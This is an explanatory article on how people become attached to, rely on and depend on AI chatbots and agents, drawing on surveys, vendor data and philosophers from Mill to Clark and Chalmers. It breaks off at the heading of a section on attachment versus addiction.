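# Human attachment to AI agents and dependence on AI for everyday decisions

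## What attachment, reliance and dependence on AI mean

Human dependence on AI is reliance on an AI system, or attachment to one, that a person could not give up without difficulty or loss. Psychologists study it as a kind of relationship. AI safety researchers care about it because it affects whether people can still correct the systems they use. People grew fond of conversational programs as early as the 1960s, but the subject became a public concern only after ChatGPT launched in late 2022. ChatGPT introduced the general public to large language models, programs that learn to produce fluent text by training on enormous amounts of it. Chatbots based on these models now answer questions on almost any topic, store what a user told them months ago, and increasingly send messages and make purchases for the user.

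### Five terms and one user

An invented but ordinary case illustrates the terms. Ines, a nurse, starts by asking a chatbot for recipes. Some months later she tells it about a quarrel with her sister, and after that she talks to it most evenings. When the company enables the chatbot to act for her, she lets it answer routine messages and book her trains. Her story broadly fits OpenAI's own data. *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that the longer people have used ChatGPT, the more often they turn to it and the more kinds of task they give it.

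Reliance means acting on a system's output or letting the system act, whether or not this is wise, so Ines relies on the chatbot from the first recipe she cooks. Overreliance is reliance beyond what the system's quality or the user's aims justify. Ines overrelies if she takes drug doses from a chatbot that gets one in fifty wrong and never checks them. She also overrelies if she wanted to learn to cook but after a year still cannot make soup without asking, even if all the recipes were good.

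Attachment is an emotional bond. An attached user seeks out the chatbot and would be distressed to lose it. Delegation is handing over a judgment, decision or action to an AI. Dependence begins when giving up the AI would be hard or leave the user worse off.

Attachment, reliance, delegation and dependence can easily occur separately. Ines can treasure her evening talks with an agent and never follow its advice. She can let it book her trains and feel nothing for it. She can delegate a judgment by asking it to choose between two flats, then rent the one it didn't choose. A colleague who reads its suggestions about shift patterns but makes up her own mind relies on it to some degree but delegates nothing. Dependence doesn't require affection or error. After an agent has run her calendar and correspondence for two years, leaving it might take Ines weeks of work, even if it performs well and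 she cares little about it. If she instead trusts one bad answer and never uses the agent again, she has overrelied on it without becoming dependent.

These concepts overlap, since overreliance is always a kind of reliance, and dependence always involves reliance or attachment. Still, it is easy to mistake evidence that people are fond of chatbots for evidence that they cannot make decisions without them.

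### What different systems control

A recommender system is software that chooses which posts, videos or products a person sees next. An AI companion, such as Replika or Character.AI, is a chatbot that people use mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support, and it influences how they feel. A general assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, shapes the advice people get. An AI agent acts toward a user's goals with some independence, so it affects what happens in the user's name. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines agents similarly, as systems that complete multi-step actions for users.

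The difference matters most when something goes wrong. A bad recommendation wastes ten minutes. Ines can ignore bad advice if she notices that it is bad, but an agent may have already sent the wrong message to her sister by the time Ines learns of the mistake.

One product can play several of these roles, as Ines's chatbot did. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (Chen, Xue and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 673 Chinese users of conversational AI, of whom 474 regarded the AI as a confidant, friend, romantic partner or family member. Nearly three quarters of these mainly used general-purpose systems rather than role-play apps. The researchers set quotas for each type of relationship, so the survey can't estimate how common such bonds are, but it shows that people can form them without a companion app. Users of role-play apps reported stronger bonds, by about half a standard deviation.

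### Why people bond with software

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a program whose best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. It searched each typed sentence for keywords, picked the highest-ranked one, and applied a rule that rearranged the user's words into a reply, changing "my" to "your", for example. If it found no keyword, it printed a stock phrase inviting the user to go on. It had no representation of the user or their problems. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges so that she could continue in private. The episode troubled him, and in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he argued that people should never hand certain judgments to computers.

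In experiments in the 1990s, Clifford Nass and colleagues found that people apply social rules to computers that display social cues, even though they know what a computer is. People can therefore anthropomorphise a machine, or attribute human traits to it, without being mistaken about what it is. In *Large Language Models in the UK*, a survey from the Oxford Internet Institute, Enock and Margetts (2026) asked people who use chatbots at least weekly how human-like the interactions feel. About 45% answered "slightly", 36% "moderately", 12% "not at all" and 5% "completely".

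Chen and colleagues point out that a social reflex does not explain why a bond deepens over months, and they draw on two other theories. Attachment theory, which began with infants and their mothers, suggests that a chatbot can serve as a "safe haven", something to turn to in distress, because it is always available and responds consistently. Ines can use the chatbot at three in the morning, when her sister is asleep. Research on parasocial, or one-sided, relationships explains how viewers become attached to television presenters who do not know they exist. Unlike a presenter, a chatbot answers, adapts to the individual and stores earlier conversations, so the relationship appears mutual.

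Memory also gives the user something to lose. Chen and colleagues interviewed 52 people, mostly young women, who already had an emotional relationship with an AI, and 33 of them described distress when it became unavailable or lost its memory. One logged in on a new phone, found that the AI no longer had any record of her, and compared the feeling to losing a close friend of many years. The interviewers had asked how people would feel if their whole chat history vanished, which will have prompted some of these answers. The interviews also suggest that users are not simply deceived. Twenty-one participants spoke of the AI as having a consciousness of its own, while fourteen described it as fundamentally a data-driven program, and the researchers found both attitudes in the same discussions.

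It is less clear how much each feature contributes. Chen and colleagues list memory, a consistent persona and emotional responsiveness as features for later studies to test. It is fairly certain that developers choose how much of each to build in. In an October 2025 paper that TIME quotes, Google DeepMind researchers called the degree of human-likeness a design decision and noted that developers have many commercial incentives to increase it.

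### How researchers measure it

Most measurement relies on questionnaires. From their interviews Chen and colleagues built the Human–AI Affective Bonding Inventory, or HAABI, a set of 20 statements that a respondent rates from 1 (completely disagree) to 5 (completely agree). The statements fall into four groups:

- Emotional realism, the sense that the bond is genuine: "I believe the AI genuinely cares about me."
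- Separation anxiety, which includes a statement about feeling heartbroken if, after a system update, the AI no longer recognized the user.
- Emotional investment: "I often proactively share my daily life with the AI."
- Romantic intimacy: "I enjoy having intimate interactions with the AI."

People who saw the AI as a tool or assistant averaged 2.2 on the scale, compared with 3.6 for those who called it a confidant or emotional outlet and 4.2 for those who called it a friend, partner or family member. This suggests the scale is consistent but shows little else, because the respondents sorted themselves into these groups and then answered questions about the same feelings.

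Companies routinely record engagement, such as time spent or messages sent, but hours of use are a poor measure of attachment. Someone who codes with an assistant all day may feel nothing for it. Among the emotionally bonded users, HAABI scores correlated only weakly with daily time spent with the AI (0.27, where 1 would be a perfect correlation) and more strongly with the share of interaction that was emotional (0.44).

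The scale has weaknesses that affect how any figure based on it should be read. Respondents may understate romantic or sexual use out of embarrassment. The researchers dropped every reverse-worded item because those items clustered together statistically, so a person who tends to agree with any statement will score as deeply bonded. The sample was young, with an average age of 23, and almost entirely university-educated. The most important limitation is that the HAABI measures attachment rather than dependence. Its separation items come close to dependence, but respondents are predicting their own distress, and no item covers whether they could still make a decision alone. Overreliance is even harder to measure by questionnaire, because a researcher has to know how good the system's answers were, and the user often doesn't know.

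Service outages can test people's predictions about how they would react to losing access to AI. AISI followed a Character.AI Reddit community of more than two million members through several outages. Posts normally arrived at about 33 an hour, but during one June outage the rate rose to more than 30 times that. Many of the posts described anxiety, restlessness, lost sleep or neglected responsibilities. Unlike questionnaire answers, these posts show how people behave when they actually lose access, but the people who post during an outage are presumably those who mind it most.

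Companies can also search the conversations themselves. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) separates healthy engagement from emotional reliance, whose signs include exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of real-world relationships, well-being or obligations. Because such attachment is rare, even an accurate classifier can produce many false alarms. Suppose 100 in every 100,000 users have it, and a classifier catches 90 of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand of everyone else. It would flag about 190 people, more than half of them wrongly. OpenAI says it accepts some false positives to miss fewer real cases. A classifier also cannot find users who are deeply attached but never write anything that shows it. Some studies therefore combine methods. MIT Media Lab researchers and OpenAI used both users' own reports and an analysis of their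 conversations, and the Media Lab team also ran a four-week randomized trial with nearly 1,000 people.

### How common it is

Around half of American adults and 64% of teenagers use chatbots, according to a 2026 Pew survey cited in the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026).

The two main British surveys report similar figures for emotional use of AI, but they measure different things. In AISI's census-matched sample of 2,028 people, 33% had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Enock and Margetts surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025 and found that 31% of weekly chatbot users turn to them at least occasionally for personal and emotional support. Their question covered both talking through relationship problems and getting help with important decisions, so it combines confiding with seeking advice. A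 fifth of their whole sample had tried an AI companion, though almost a third of those had done so only once or twice.

The Oxford sample probably over-represents chatbot enthusiasts. It came from an online panel, and 93% of respondents had used a chatbot, compared with 58% in a 2026 Ipsos study for the BBC that Enock and Margetts cite. Unadjusted, the Oxford figures imply that about 21% of British adults seek personal support from chatbots at least occasionally. If the same 31% applies to Ipsos's smaller pool of weekly users, the share is closer to 11%.

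The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University found that 27% of US adults who use the internet have used AI for social, emotional or personal purposes. In May 2026 it surveyed 1,000 of these users, and 38% agreed that they would feel a personal loss without AI. But only 24% said they would miss talking to it about personal matters "a lot", and 36% said they would not miss it at all. The 38% who would feel a loss make up only about one in ten US adults who use the internet.

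OpenAI's estimate is far lower. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users and 0.03% of messages show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment, and warned that both numbers might change materially as its methods improved. Platformer calculated that the user share equaled 1.2 million people a week at the time. The 24% in the Elon survey who would miss AI a lot are about 6% of internet-using adults, roughly forty times OpenAI's share. The two results are compatible because many more people would miss a chatbot than would show attachment in what they type, and OpenAI counted only one week of one product. The surveys are a better guide to how many people have some emotional stake in AI, while OpenAI's number is closer to a count of the people a clinician might worry about.

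Figures on advice come almost entirely from vendors and vary with the definition. According to an internal OpenAI document described in Sky TG24's *Se il chatbot diventa il nostro personal guru* (2026), about 15% of ChatGPT conversations seek life advice, and nearly half of those concern relationships. OpenAI did not publish this statistic; *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an employee gave the document to the New York Times. The company's public data use a looser category, practical advice. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) puts it at 28.1% of requests, the largest share of any use. Ines's recipes would plausibly count as practical advice, and her quarrel with her sister as life advice.

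Anthropic sampled a million conversations with its assistant Claude from March and April 2026 and found that about 6% of those it reviewed sought personal guidance, according to the University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice*. Health and careers each made up about a quarter of these, and relationships only 12%. Relationship advice therefore accounts for less than 1% of Claude conversations, against roughly 7% on ChatGPT. Different audiences and different definitions probably each explain part of the gap. ForkLog's *The Overstated Popularity of AI Emotional Support* reports that an earlier Anthropic analysis found just 2.9%. The difference between the two Anthropic figures isn't evidence of growth, because the earlier study counted emotional support and personal advice, while the newer one includes job offers and personal finance. These figures are also shares of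 conversations rather than people, so someone who has fifty chats about spreadsheets and one about whether to leave her husband adds very little to the percentage.

For agents the evidence is more indirect. 凤凰网's *OpenAI披露ChatGPT全球10亿用户画像* (2026), a Chinese news report on OpenAI's figures of August 2026, describes more than a billion users moving from asking questions toward having tasks done. They were more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT to complete a task or create content at work as outside it, where asking was still the largest category. These are again vendor figures, and "completing a task" includes drafting a text, which delegates less than letting software send it. AISI classified more than 1,000 public connectors that let AI systems operate financial services, and found that between December 2024 and July 2025 new connectors increasingly allowed systems to execute transactions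 as well as read data. This is evidence of what developers were offering in mid-2025, but not of how many people let AI systems handle their money.

King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) found that 42% of 2,055 UK adults polled in June 2026 deliberately limit how much AI they use. Their most common reasons were privacy and security (29%) and a preference for working the way they already do (22%), so the poll is weak evidence that people fear dependence in particular. It also doesn't show that people keep to their limits, and 70% thought that avoiding AI altogether would be difficult or impossible. Generation Z were more likely than millennials or boomers both to use AI regularly and to limit their use.

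### Four views of dependence

Some writers hold that dependence harms people even when the advice is good, because people who hand over their decisions stop exercising their own judgment. Others answer that leaning on AI is ordinary and often beneficial, much like leaning on a doctor, a friend or a map. A third view is that depending on AI could keep people safe, if a trustworthy system protected them from errors and dangers they would handle badly alone. Opponents of this view reply that dependence weakens human control of AI through enfeeblement, the gradual loss of the knowledge and ability needed to manage without machines. Eventually, they argue, people can no longer recognize a system's mistakes or cope with switching it off.

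## The view that dependence harms people even when the advice is good

Some people think that a life directed by an adviser is worse for the person living it, even if the adviser is always right. This is harder to defend than an objection to bad advice. Suppose Ines asks her chatbot which job to take, which flat to rent and whether to forgive her sister, and every answer is better than the one she would have reached alone. People who hold this view think she has still lost something important.

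### Altman's two remarks

According to the transcript in Sequoia Capital's *Sam Altman of OpenAI on Building the ‘Core AI Subscription’* (2025), Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told start-up founders and investors in May 2025 that young people don't really make life decisions without asking ChatGPT. He said that it has the full context on every person in their lives, and he passed no judgment on their using it this way.

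By July he sounded less comfortable. In the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference* (2025), he described young people who feel unable to make any decision without telling ChatGPT everything, and who plan to do whatever it says. Even if its advice were far better than any human therapist's, he said, collectively deciding to live the way AI tells us "feels bad and dangerous".

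Altman called the behavior common but gave no figures. He also described two different habits, asking ChatGPT before making a decision and doing whatever it says. People who only ask for advice may still weigh the answer and reject it, so the argument that dependence harms people even when the advice is good applies mainly to those who let ChatGPT decide for them.

Altman didn't explain why this feels bad. He doesn't object to delegation itself, since he said at the same conference that he would like an AI agent to answer messages for him. The quality of the advice doesn't seem to trouble him either. He thought ChatGPT was a better diagnostician than most doctors, though he wouldn't trust it with his health unless a human doctor was involved. His feeling may only be unease about something new, so it needs an argument to support it. Researchers have proposed several. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026),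 a review of 102 papers on human-computer interaction, sorts the risks they describe into four groups: agency, authorship, the capacity for relationships, and meaning. The review categorizes researchers' concerns but doesn't measure how often these harms occur.

Messages to a partner are a good test of these worries, because people disagree about whether anything is wrong with delegating them. Suppose Ines lets her agent write every message to her partner, Tomas. The agent can search their whole correspondence, so it asks about his mother's operation on the right day. Its messages are warmer and better timed than hers were, and both Tomas and Ines are happier.

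### Mill on choosing

In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill gave three reasons not to follow custom merely because it is custom. First, other people's experience may be too narrow, or they may have misread it. Second, their conclusions may be sound but wrong for the person following them. Third, even a sound and suitable custom does nothing to develop someone who follows it only because others do.

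A good AI adviser could overcome much of this. It can draw on far more experience than any village or family, and if it has the details of everyone in Ines's life, it can fit its advice to her. But Mill's point about development applies however good the advice is. He thought that people exercise perception, judgment and even moral preference only when they make choices, and that these powers, like muscles, improve only with use. He argued that someone who lets the world plan his life needs only the ability to imitate, whereas someone who plans it himself has to observe, foresee consequences, gather material, decide, and then stick to the decision. Mill granted that the person who only imitates might be "guided in some good path, and kept out of harm's way", but asked what his "comparative worth as a human being" would be.

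Mill predicts that unused faculties weaken. He also makes the value judgment that using them is part of a good human life, so a person who never uses them has missed something even if nothing ever goes wrong.

In *The hidden risk of letting AI decide*, the psychologist Joe Árvai gives a modern version of the prediction. He writes that a thoughtful decision means understanding the problem and honestly comparing several options before settling on an answer. Few people do this naturally, he argues, so they need practice, and an AI that supplies a finished answer takes that practice away. The essay reports no experiment in which people got worse at deciding. Users can also ask a chatbot for options and trade-offs instead of a verdict.

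The philosopher John Danaher, in *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants* (2018), accepts that people may well get worse at the tasks they hand over, but he doubts that this always matters. For example, he has stopped tracking his own spending because his bank's software does it, and he saves more money than before. He argues that anyone who objects to AI assistance in general has to show either that the decline spreads beyond the task or that it affects an ability so valuable that life is much worse without it.

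Mill's defenders can reply that choosing is such an ability, because people need it in every part of life. Writing to Tomas about milk takes almost no judgment, but noticing from two short replies that he is upset, and deciding whether to apologize or wait, takes nearly everything on Mill's list. If the agent does the noticing and deciding every day, Ines gets less practice at understanding the person she most needs to understand.

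But people can practise a skill in more than one place. Ines makes hard decisions on her ward all day, and if she also talks to Tomas face to face every evening, she might lose very little. Mill's argument is therefore strong against handing over nearly every decision, as the young people in Altman's July remark do, but fairly weak against handing over one kind of task.

### Choices that express a person

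According to the argument from authorship, a choice expresses a person's values only if that person made it. This argument applies even if dependence doesn't weaken any of the person's mental abilities.

In *The Significance of Choice*, a set of lectures from the 1980s, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon separates several reasons for wanting to choose. In a restaurant, choosing is useful because a diner usually knows what he likes, but if a friend knows the cuisine better, he does well to let the friend order. Choosing can also have what Scanlon calls "demonstrative" value. He wants to choose his wife's anniversary present himself, even though she would pick something she liked better, because the gift then reflects his feelings, his attention to her tastes and his imagination. He also wants to choose his own furniture and write his own lectures, though a decorator or a talented graduate student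 might do it better, and he feels this more strongly about his career and how to live.

This partly explains Altman's unease. Better advice makes Ines more likely to end up in a job that suits her, which is the kind of value in the restaurant example. But if she took the job because the chatbot told her to, better advice doesn't make the job express what she cares about.

Scanlon also describes a "symbolic" value in choosing for oneself. He might prefer to order his own meal, even if it is worse, so as not to look ignorant in front of his friends. This is a poor reason to object to AI, because asking ChatGPT would make him look ignorant only while most people choose unaided.

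Messages to a partner are much like the anniversary present. Another philosopher, Evan Selinger, called apps such as BroApp deceptive because they automatically texted men's girlfriends so that the men could spend more time with their friends. Danaher replies that such apps need not be deceptive, since a person who dictates three affectionate messages on Monday for delivery during the week may mean every word. He takes more seriously Selinger's objection that an affectionate message is often valuable because the sender is thinking of the recipient at that moment. But he adds that this objection applies only to messages valued mainly for that attention, so nothing is lost if Ines's agent tells Tomas that she is running late.

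Danaher's defense of sincerity works for people who dictate their own messages, but an agent that composes messages for Ines can tell Tomas she is worried about his mother when she isn't.

However, authorship is a matter of degree. If Ines tells the agent that she is sorry and why, and it only chooses the wording, the apology is still largely hers. Scanlon also doesn't think that people always want outcomes to reflect them. If a friend and a stranger were competing for a job, he might prefer that someone else decide. His argument gives people a reason to keep some choices for themselves, but they will disagree about which ones.

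### Care as a set of skills

Scanlon's gift-giver already has feelings and tastes to express. The philosopher B. Scot Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, is concerned with how people come to have them. By care he means that things matter to a person, whether or not the person feels affection or is morally good: he notes that drug cartels care about their business. People do not have a fixed stock of values waiting for a machine to find, he argues. They form values by caring, and caring consists of four skills:

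- Receptivity is being struck by something before working out whether it is useful, as happens when people fall in love.
- Articulation is turning a vague sense that something is wrong into words that other people can act on. The phrase "sexual harassment" did this for women who had lacked a name for how their employers and colleagues treated them.
- Commitment under uncertainty is staking oneself on a person or project without a guarantee, and without knowing how one's own concerns will change along the way.
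- Coordination is the work of making requests and promises, repairing misunderstandings and holding one another to account.

All four need constant practice because caring about something is never finished. A system that resolves every ambiguity and picks the best option takes away people's chances to practice. Rousse is reinterpreting the danger that the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls enfeeblement. He thinks people risk losing their involvement in the world as well as their know-how.

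Suppose Ines comes home uneasy after a weekend with Tomas. If she had to write to him herself, she would have to work out whether she was jealous, tired or bored. If her agent sends him something kind instead, she never finds out. If Tomas has an agent too, the two programs can settle most things between them. In *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, an October 2025 episode of Conversations with Tyler, Altman imagined much the same arrangement for colleagues, in which each person's agent would work out most matters with the other's and escalate to the humans when necessary. That sounds like a good way to arrange a meeting, but working things out with each other is a large part of being a couple.

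Rousse gives the best explanation of how flawless advice could harm someone. Advice is usually right or wrong relative to what a person already wants, so an adviser could serve Ines's present wishes perfectly while she gradually lost the ability to form new ones. Mill similarly feared that people who never follow their own nature end up with "no nature to follow".

It is also the most speculative of the arguments. Rousse offers examples and reasoning but no data to show that people who delegate more come to care less. A draft might even help some people who can't find the words, because they may see that the agent's version is wrong and discover what they do feel. Rousse could accept this, because he judges a system by whether it supports or replaces the user's own effort to put things into words. He could still object to an agent that writes every message, since it replaces that effort.

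### Company that asks for nothing

Sherry Turkle, an MIT psychologist who has studied people's relationships with computers for more than four decades, is concerned about how chatbots affect people's relationships with each other. In *Lifting a few with my chatbot* (Harvard Gazette, 2024), she reports users telling her that people disappoint, judge and abandon them and are exhausting to deal with, while a chatbot does none of this. In *Reclaiming Conversation in the Age of AI*, Turkle replies that people need this friction because working through differences teaches them to understand someone unlike themselves. A chatbot has nothing at stake in a conversation and no life that the user is part of.

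Undemanding company could make human company harder to bear by leaving people out of practice. In a review of Turkle's new book, Cooperman (2026) quotes her prediction that generations who grow up with an ideal companion in their pocket "won't develop the capacity for human reciprocity". People could also find human company harder to bear because they compare it with a chatbot's. Ines might find her sister more tiring than she did a year ago, even though her sister hasn't changed. In an NPR interview summarized by MIT News, Turkle acknowledged that relationships with chatbots can be beneficial but warned that they could set unrealistic expectations for real ones.

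With the messages to Tomas, the agent shields Ines from the difficult parts of his company rather than providing company itself. She never has to sit with an angry message and think about how to answer, so when they quarrel in the kitchen she is out of practice and no longer used to the discomfort. Similarly, Turkle thinks writing a love letter is a chance to reflect on one's deepest feelings, and that a person who edits an AI's draft largely misses that chance.

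Turkle's interviews and fieldwork are good evidence of what attracts people to chatbots. They are weaker evidence that chatbots make people less tolerant of each other, since people who already find company exhausting have more reason to prefer a machine. Researchers can check her claim by following users over time to see whether they come to find other people harder to be with.

### If the user happily consents

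Suppose Ines has thought about all of this and still wants the agent to write to Tomas.

Ines's consent weakens the argument from authorship most. Scanlon ties the value of a choice to the reasons a person has for wanting to make it. If Ines doesn't care about expressing herself in text messages, and would rather spend the time cooking for Tomas, she loses little by Scanlon's standard. Danaher points out that a person who defers to an AI can still have her own reasons for deferring. But Ines can't consent for Tomas, who may value the messages because he believes she is thinking of him. If he knows about the agent and doesn't mind, little of the objection remains.

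Mill's argument still applies. He held that people use their faculties in proportion to how much of their conduct they decide for themselves, so someone who freely chooses to delegate and then leaves the decisions to an AI for years uses them very little. His judgment of a person's worth also doesn't depend on her being unhappy. The critics' strongest objection is that a contented Ines is at most less admirable, not worse off. Mill would answer that individuality is one of the main ingredients of happiness. Anyone who thinks a good life consists in feeling satisfied, or in getting what one wants, will reject that, and no experiment on chatbot users could settle the disagreement.

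Rousse and Turkle see a problem with the timing of consent, because Ines agrees now but the arrangement may later change what she cares about and whether she would notice a loss. Danaher quotes the scientist David Krakauer, who compares recommender systems to the lotus in the *Odyssey*. The sailors who ate it stopped wanting to go home, but their contentment was no evidence that the lotus was good for them. However, marriage, parenthood and religion also change what people care about, and few would dismiss a happy parent's testimony for that reason. Critics therefore need some sign of harm other than the change itself. They could ask whether Ines can still tell when Tomas is upset, and whether she could write to him herself if the agent were down for a week. If she could do both easily, Rousse and Turkle would have little reason to object in her case.

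A sound argument here would give Ines a reason to write her own messages, but it wouldn't give anyone else the right to make her. Mill wanted adults to be free to act on their own judgment at their own risk, as long as they don't harm others. Children are a different matter, because Ines knows what it is like to find her own words for someone she loves and can decide that she would rather not, while a child who has always had an agent do it can't make that comparison.

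## The view that leaning on AI is ordinary and often beneficial

People have always relied partly on other people's judgment. Ines takes the antibiotic her doctor prescribes, finds her way around unfamiliar cities with maps she could not have drawn, and learned much of her nursing from books and older colleagues. She would be worse off without this help, and few people would call her reliance on it a problem. People who see AI the same way think that depending on something reliable lets a person do more. *‘Intelligence too cheap to meter’ is AI’s next frontier, Sam Altman says* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports that Altman compared worries about AI with earlier worries about calculators and Google, tools that eventually let people concentrate on higher-level skills.

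The comparison proves little by itself, because people also depend on things that are bad for them, such as cigarettes and fortune-tellers. Defenders of reliance on AI need a way to tell good dependence from bad, and they can borrow one from philosophers writing about other subjects.

### When to follow someone else's judgment

In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz (2006) tries to explain how a person could have a duty to submit her judgment to someone else's. His answer, the service conception, is that authorities exist to serve the people they direct.

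The argument starts from reasons that people have whether or not anyone instructs them. Ines has reason to get to work on time and not to overpay for the journey. A directive has authority over her if she would act on those reasons better by trying to follow it than by working things out alone. Raz holds that such a directive replaces her own weighing of the reasons rather than merely adding to it.

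A hypothetical example shows why he wants replacement. Suppose a chatbot picks the best train 95 times in 100 and Ines picks it 70 times. If she overrides the chatbot whenever she disagrees, she will still be right only 70 times. She can do better than the chatbot only by overriding it when she knows something it didn't, such as that the platform is closed.

Raz limits this in several ways, most importantly through the independence condition, under which a directive binds only where acting correctly matters more than deciding for oneself. Authority also varies from person to person. In his earlier book *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he suggests that an expert pharmacologist may not be subject to the government's authority on the safety of drugs. He also discusses clear mistakes there, which a person can spot without redoing the reasoning. For example, if exactly one of thirty numbers has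 a decimal part, a person can tell that a whole-number total is wrong without adding them up again.

Several philosophers think that replacement goes too far. *Against Deference to Authority*, which is about obeying the state, argues that Raz's own reasoning supports only an automatic habit of obeying that people can break when they need to. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) holds that an AI's output should count as one reason among others, even when the AI is more accurate than human experts. Tsai and Ku (2024), in *Why AI may undermine phronesis and what to do about it*, recommend that people use their own reason as much as possible while heeding a superintelligent system whenever they can. A habit that users can break seems the best of these models for chatbots, because users often have facts that they never typed in.

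### A train, a medicine and a marriage

Suppose Ines asks an AI system with live timetables which train to take to a conference. She wants to arrive by nine, pay little and avoid changing twice. The system serves those aims better than her memory does, and she gains nothing by choosing the train herself. Raz's test supports deferring to the system here, even after a thousand journeys, unless she will one day need to read a timetable unaided.

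She then asks whether to start taking a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. How far it would cut her risk of a heart attack is a question of fact, and working it out herself has no value if she gets it wrong. But the chatbot will do better than she would only if it has her test results and a list of her other medicines. As a nurse, she may also do better than the chatbot on drugs she handles every day. If she can easily reach a pharmacist who would advise her better than the chatbot or her own judgment, Raz's reasoning favors the pharmacist. The decision also depends on how much muscle pain she would accept for a small reduction in risk, which is a matter of preference rather than medicine, and the chatbot can learn that only from her.

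Now suppose that she and Tomas are married, and she asks the chatbot whether to leave him. It has only her account of the marriage, so it may well give worse advice than she could give herself. Even if it could predict very accurately whether she would be happier alone, the independence condition would count against following its advice, because whom to share a life with is clearly a choice people want to make for themselves. But the condition has to be weighed against the importance of deciding correctly. If Tomas were violent, getting the decision right would matter far more than making it unaided. She can also still rely on the chatbot for related facts, such as how courts divide a house or where she could stay next week.

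Many users may draw the line in roughly the same place. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier research suggesting that people are particularly reluctant to delegate morally consequential decisions. Raz's test does not settle how many decisions resemble the marriage rather than the train, and someone who agrees with Mill about the value of choosing will think a great many do.

### Trusting what one cannot check

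*Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) makes a similar case about belief. Hardwig begins with things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because of its carburetor. Suppose a doctor has evidence for a claim and a patient has none. Hardwig argues that the patient still has good reason to believe the claim if he has good reason to think the doctor has made the necessary inquiries, even if he could never carry out the inquiry, judge its merits or understand it himself. Otherwise, Hardwig points out, people would become less rational as their culture's knowledge grew.

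Hardwig concludes that thinking for oneself is sometimes irrational. Someone who always insisted on it would end up with crude and untested beliefs. Even when doctors disagree, he argues, a patient should not read up a little and diagnose himself. Experts also rely on others. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski goes further and argues that governing oneself conscientiously leads to believing on authority, because a person who takes care over her beliefs will notice when somebody else is better placed to judge.

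Hardwig was writing about people, and his argument applies only partly to chatbots. He says that a chain of trust has to end with someone who has the evidence. If a chatbot accurately reports a clinical trial, the chain ends with the researchers who ran it. If the chatbot made the trial up, nobody in the chain has the evidence, yet it may sound just as confident to Ines. She could instead rely on how accurately the chatbot has answered similar questions, if someone has tested this. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that people can properly grant authority to a tool if they understand well enough what it does, as they do with a calculator. Hardwig also restricts his argument to claims for which there is evidence, so it applies much better to the effects of statins than to whether Tomas deserves another chance.

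### An aid that becomes part of the mind

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, question whether an aid of this sort is separate from the person. They compare two people going to the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he carries everywhere. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, and that belief was partly in the notebook.

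Four features make the case convincing. Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant, he can get at it easily, he automatically endorses what he finds there, and he consciously endorsed each entry in the past. Clark and Chalmers are less sure that the last feature is necessary.

If Otto's notebook is part of his mind, the complaint that people lose abilities by using AI needs restating. Losing the notebook would make him less capable, but so would losing part of his brain, and nobody advises him to practice living without that. A chatbot that has stored two years of Ines's appointments, recipes and family birthdays could plausibly count as part of her memory. But she cannot already have endorsed the advice it will give her next week about her sister, and if she accepts that advice automatically, she may be overrelying on the chatbot. The argument therefore supports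 using a chatbot as a memory much more than as an adviser.

It also makes control of the chatbot more important. Clark and Chalmers leave open whether Otto would believe something that another person had slipped into his notebook, but they suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as morally serious as interfering with the person. A company can change a chatbot's memory or manner for millions of people overnight. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that some users of AI companions grieve when an update changes the companion's personality.

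### When the alternative is nobody

Many defenders of AI advice compare it with what the user would have otherwise, an argument that doesn't require a theory of the mind. In the July 2025 conversation that Lichtenberg reports, Altman argued that many people in poorer countries have no doctor to see, so for them the alternative to ChatGPT is "nothing at all". He has an interest in selling ChatGPT, but that doesn't affect whether the argument is sound.

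How strongly the need for medical advice supports using chatbots depends on who uses them. Suppose, for illustration, that people guessing alone choose the right treatment 50% of the time, a chatbot 80% and a doctor 90%. If 70 of 100 patients have no doctor, 62 of the 100 get the right treatment without the chatbot, and 80 do if everyone uses it. If only 10 have no doctor, switching everyone to the chatbot lowers the number from 86 to 80. In both cases, the best results come when people with a doctor keep seeing one and the rest use the chatbot. The argument for chatbots is therefore strong for people who have no doctor, but it gives others no reason to switch. It would also weaken over time if governments used chatbots as an excuse to train fewer doctors.

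AI can also be a confidant for people who may have no one else to call, such as a widower who can't sleep. In a survey of students who used Replika, 90% reported loneliness, and 90% felt moderate to high social support from the chatbot. The survey does not show that they became less lonely, though some experiments have found that AI companions reduce loneliness. Not every lonely person will respond the same way. Ciriello, Gal and Turel (2026) surveyed 277 active users of AI companions and argue in *Not a Silver Bullet for Loneliness* that the intimacy people form with them depends on age and on how they attach to others in general.

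### Whether users are attached or addicted

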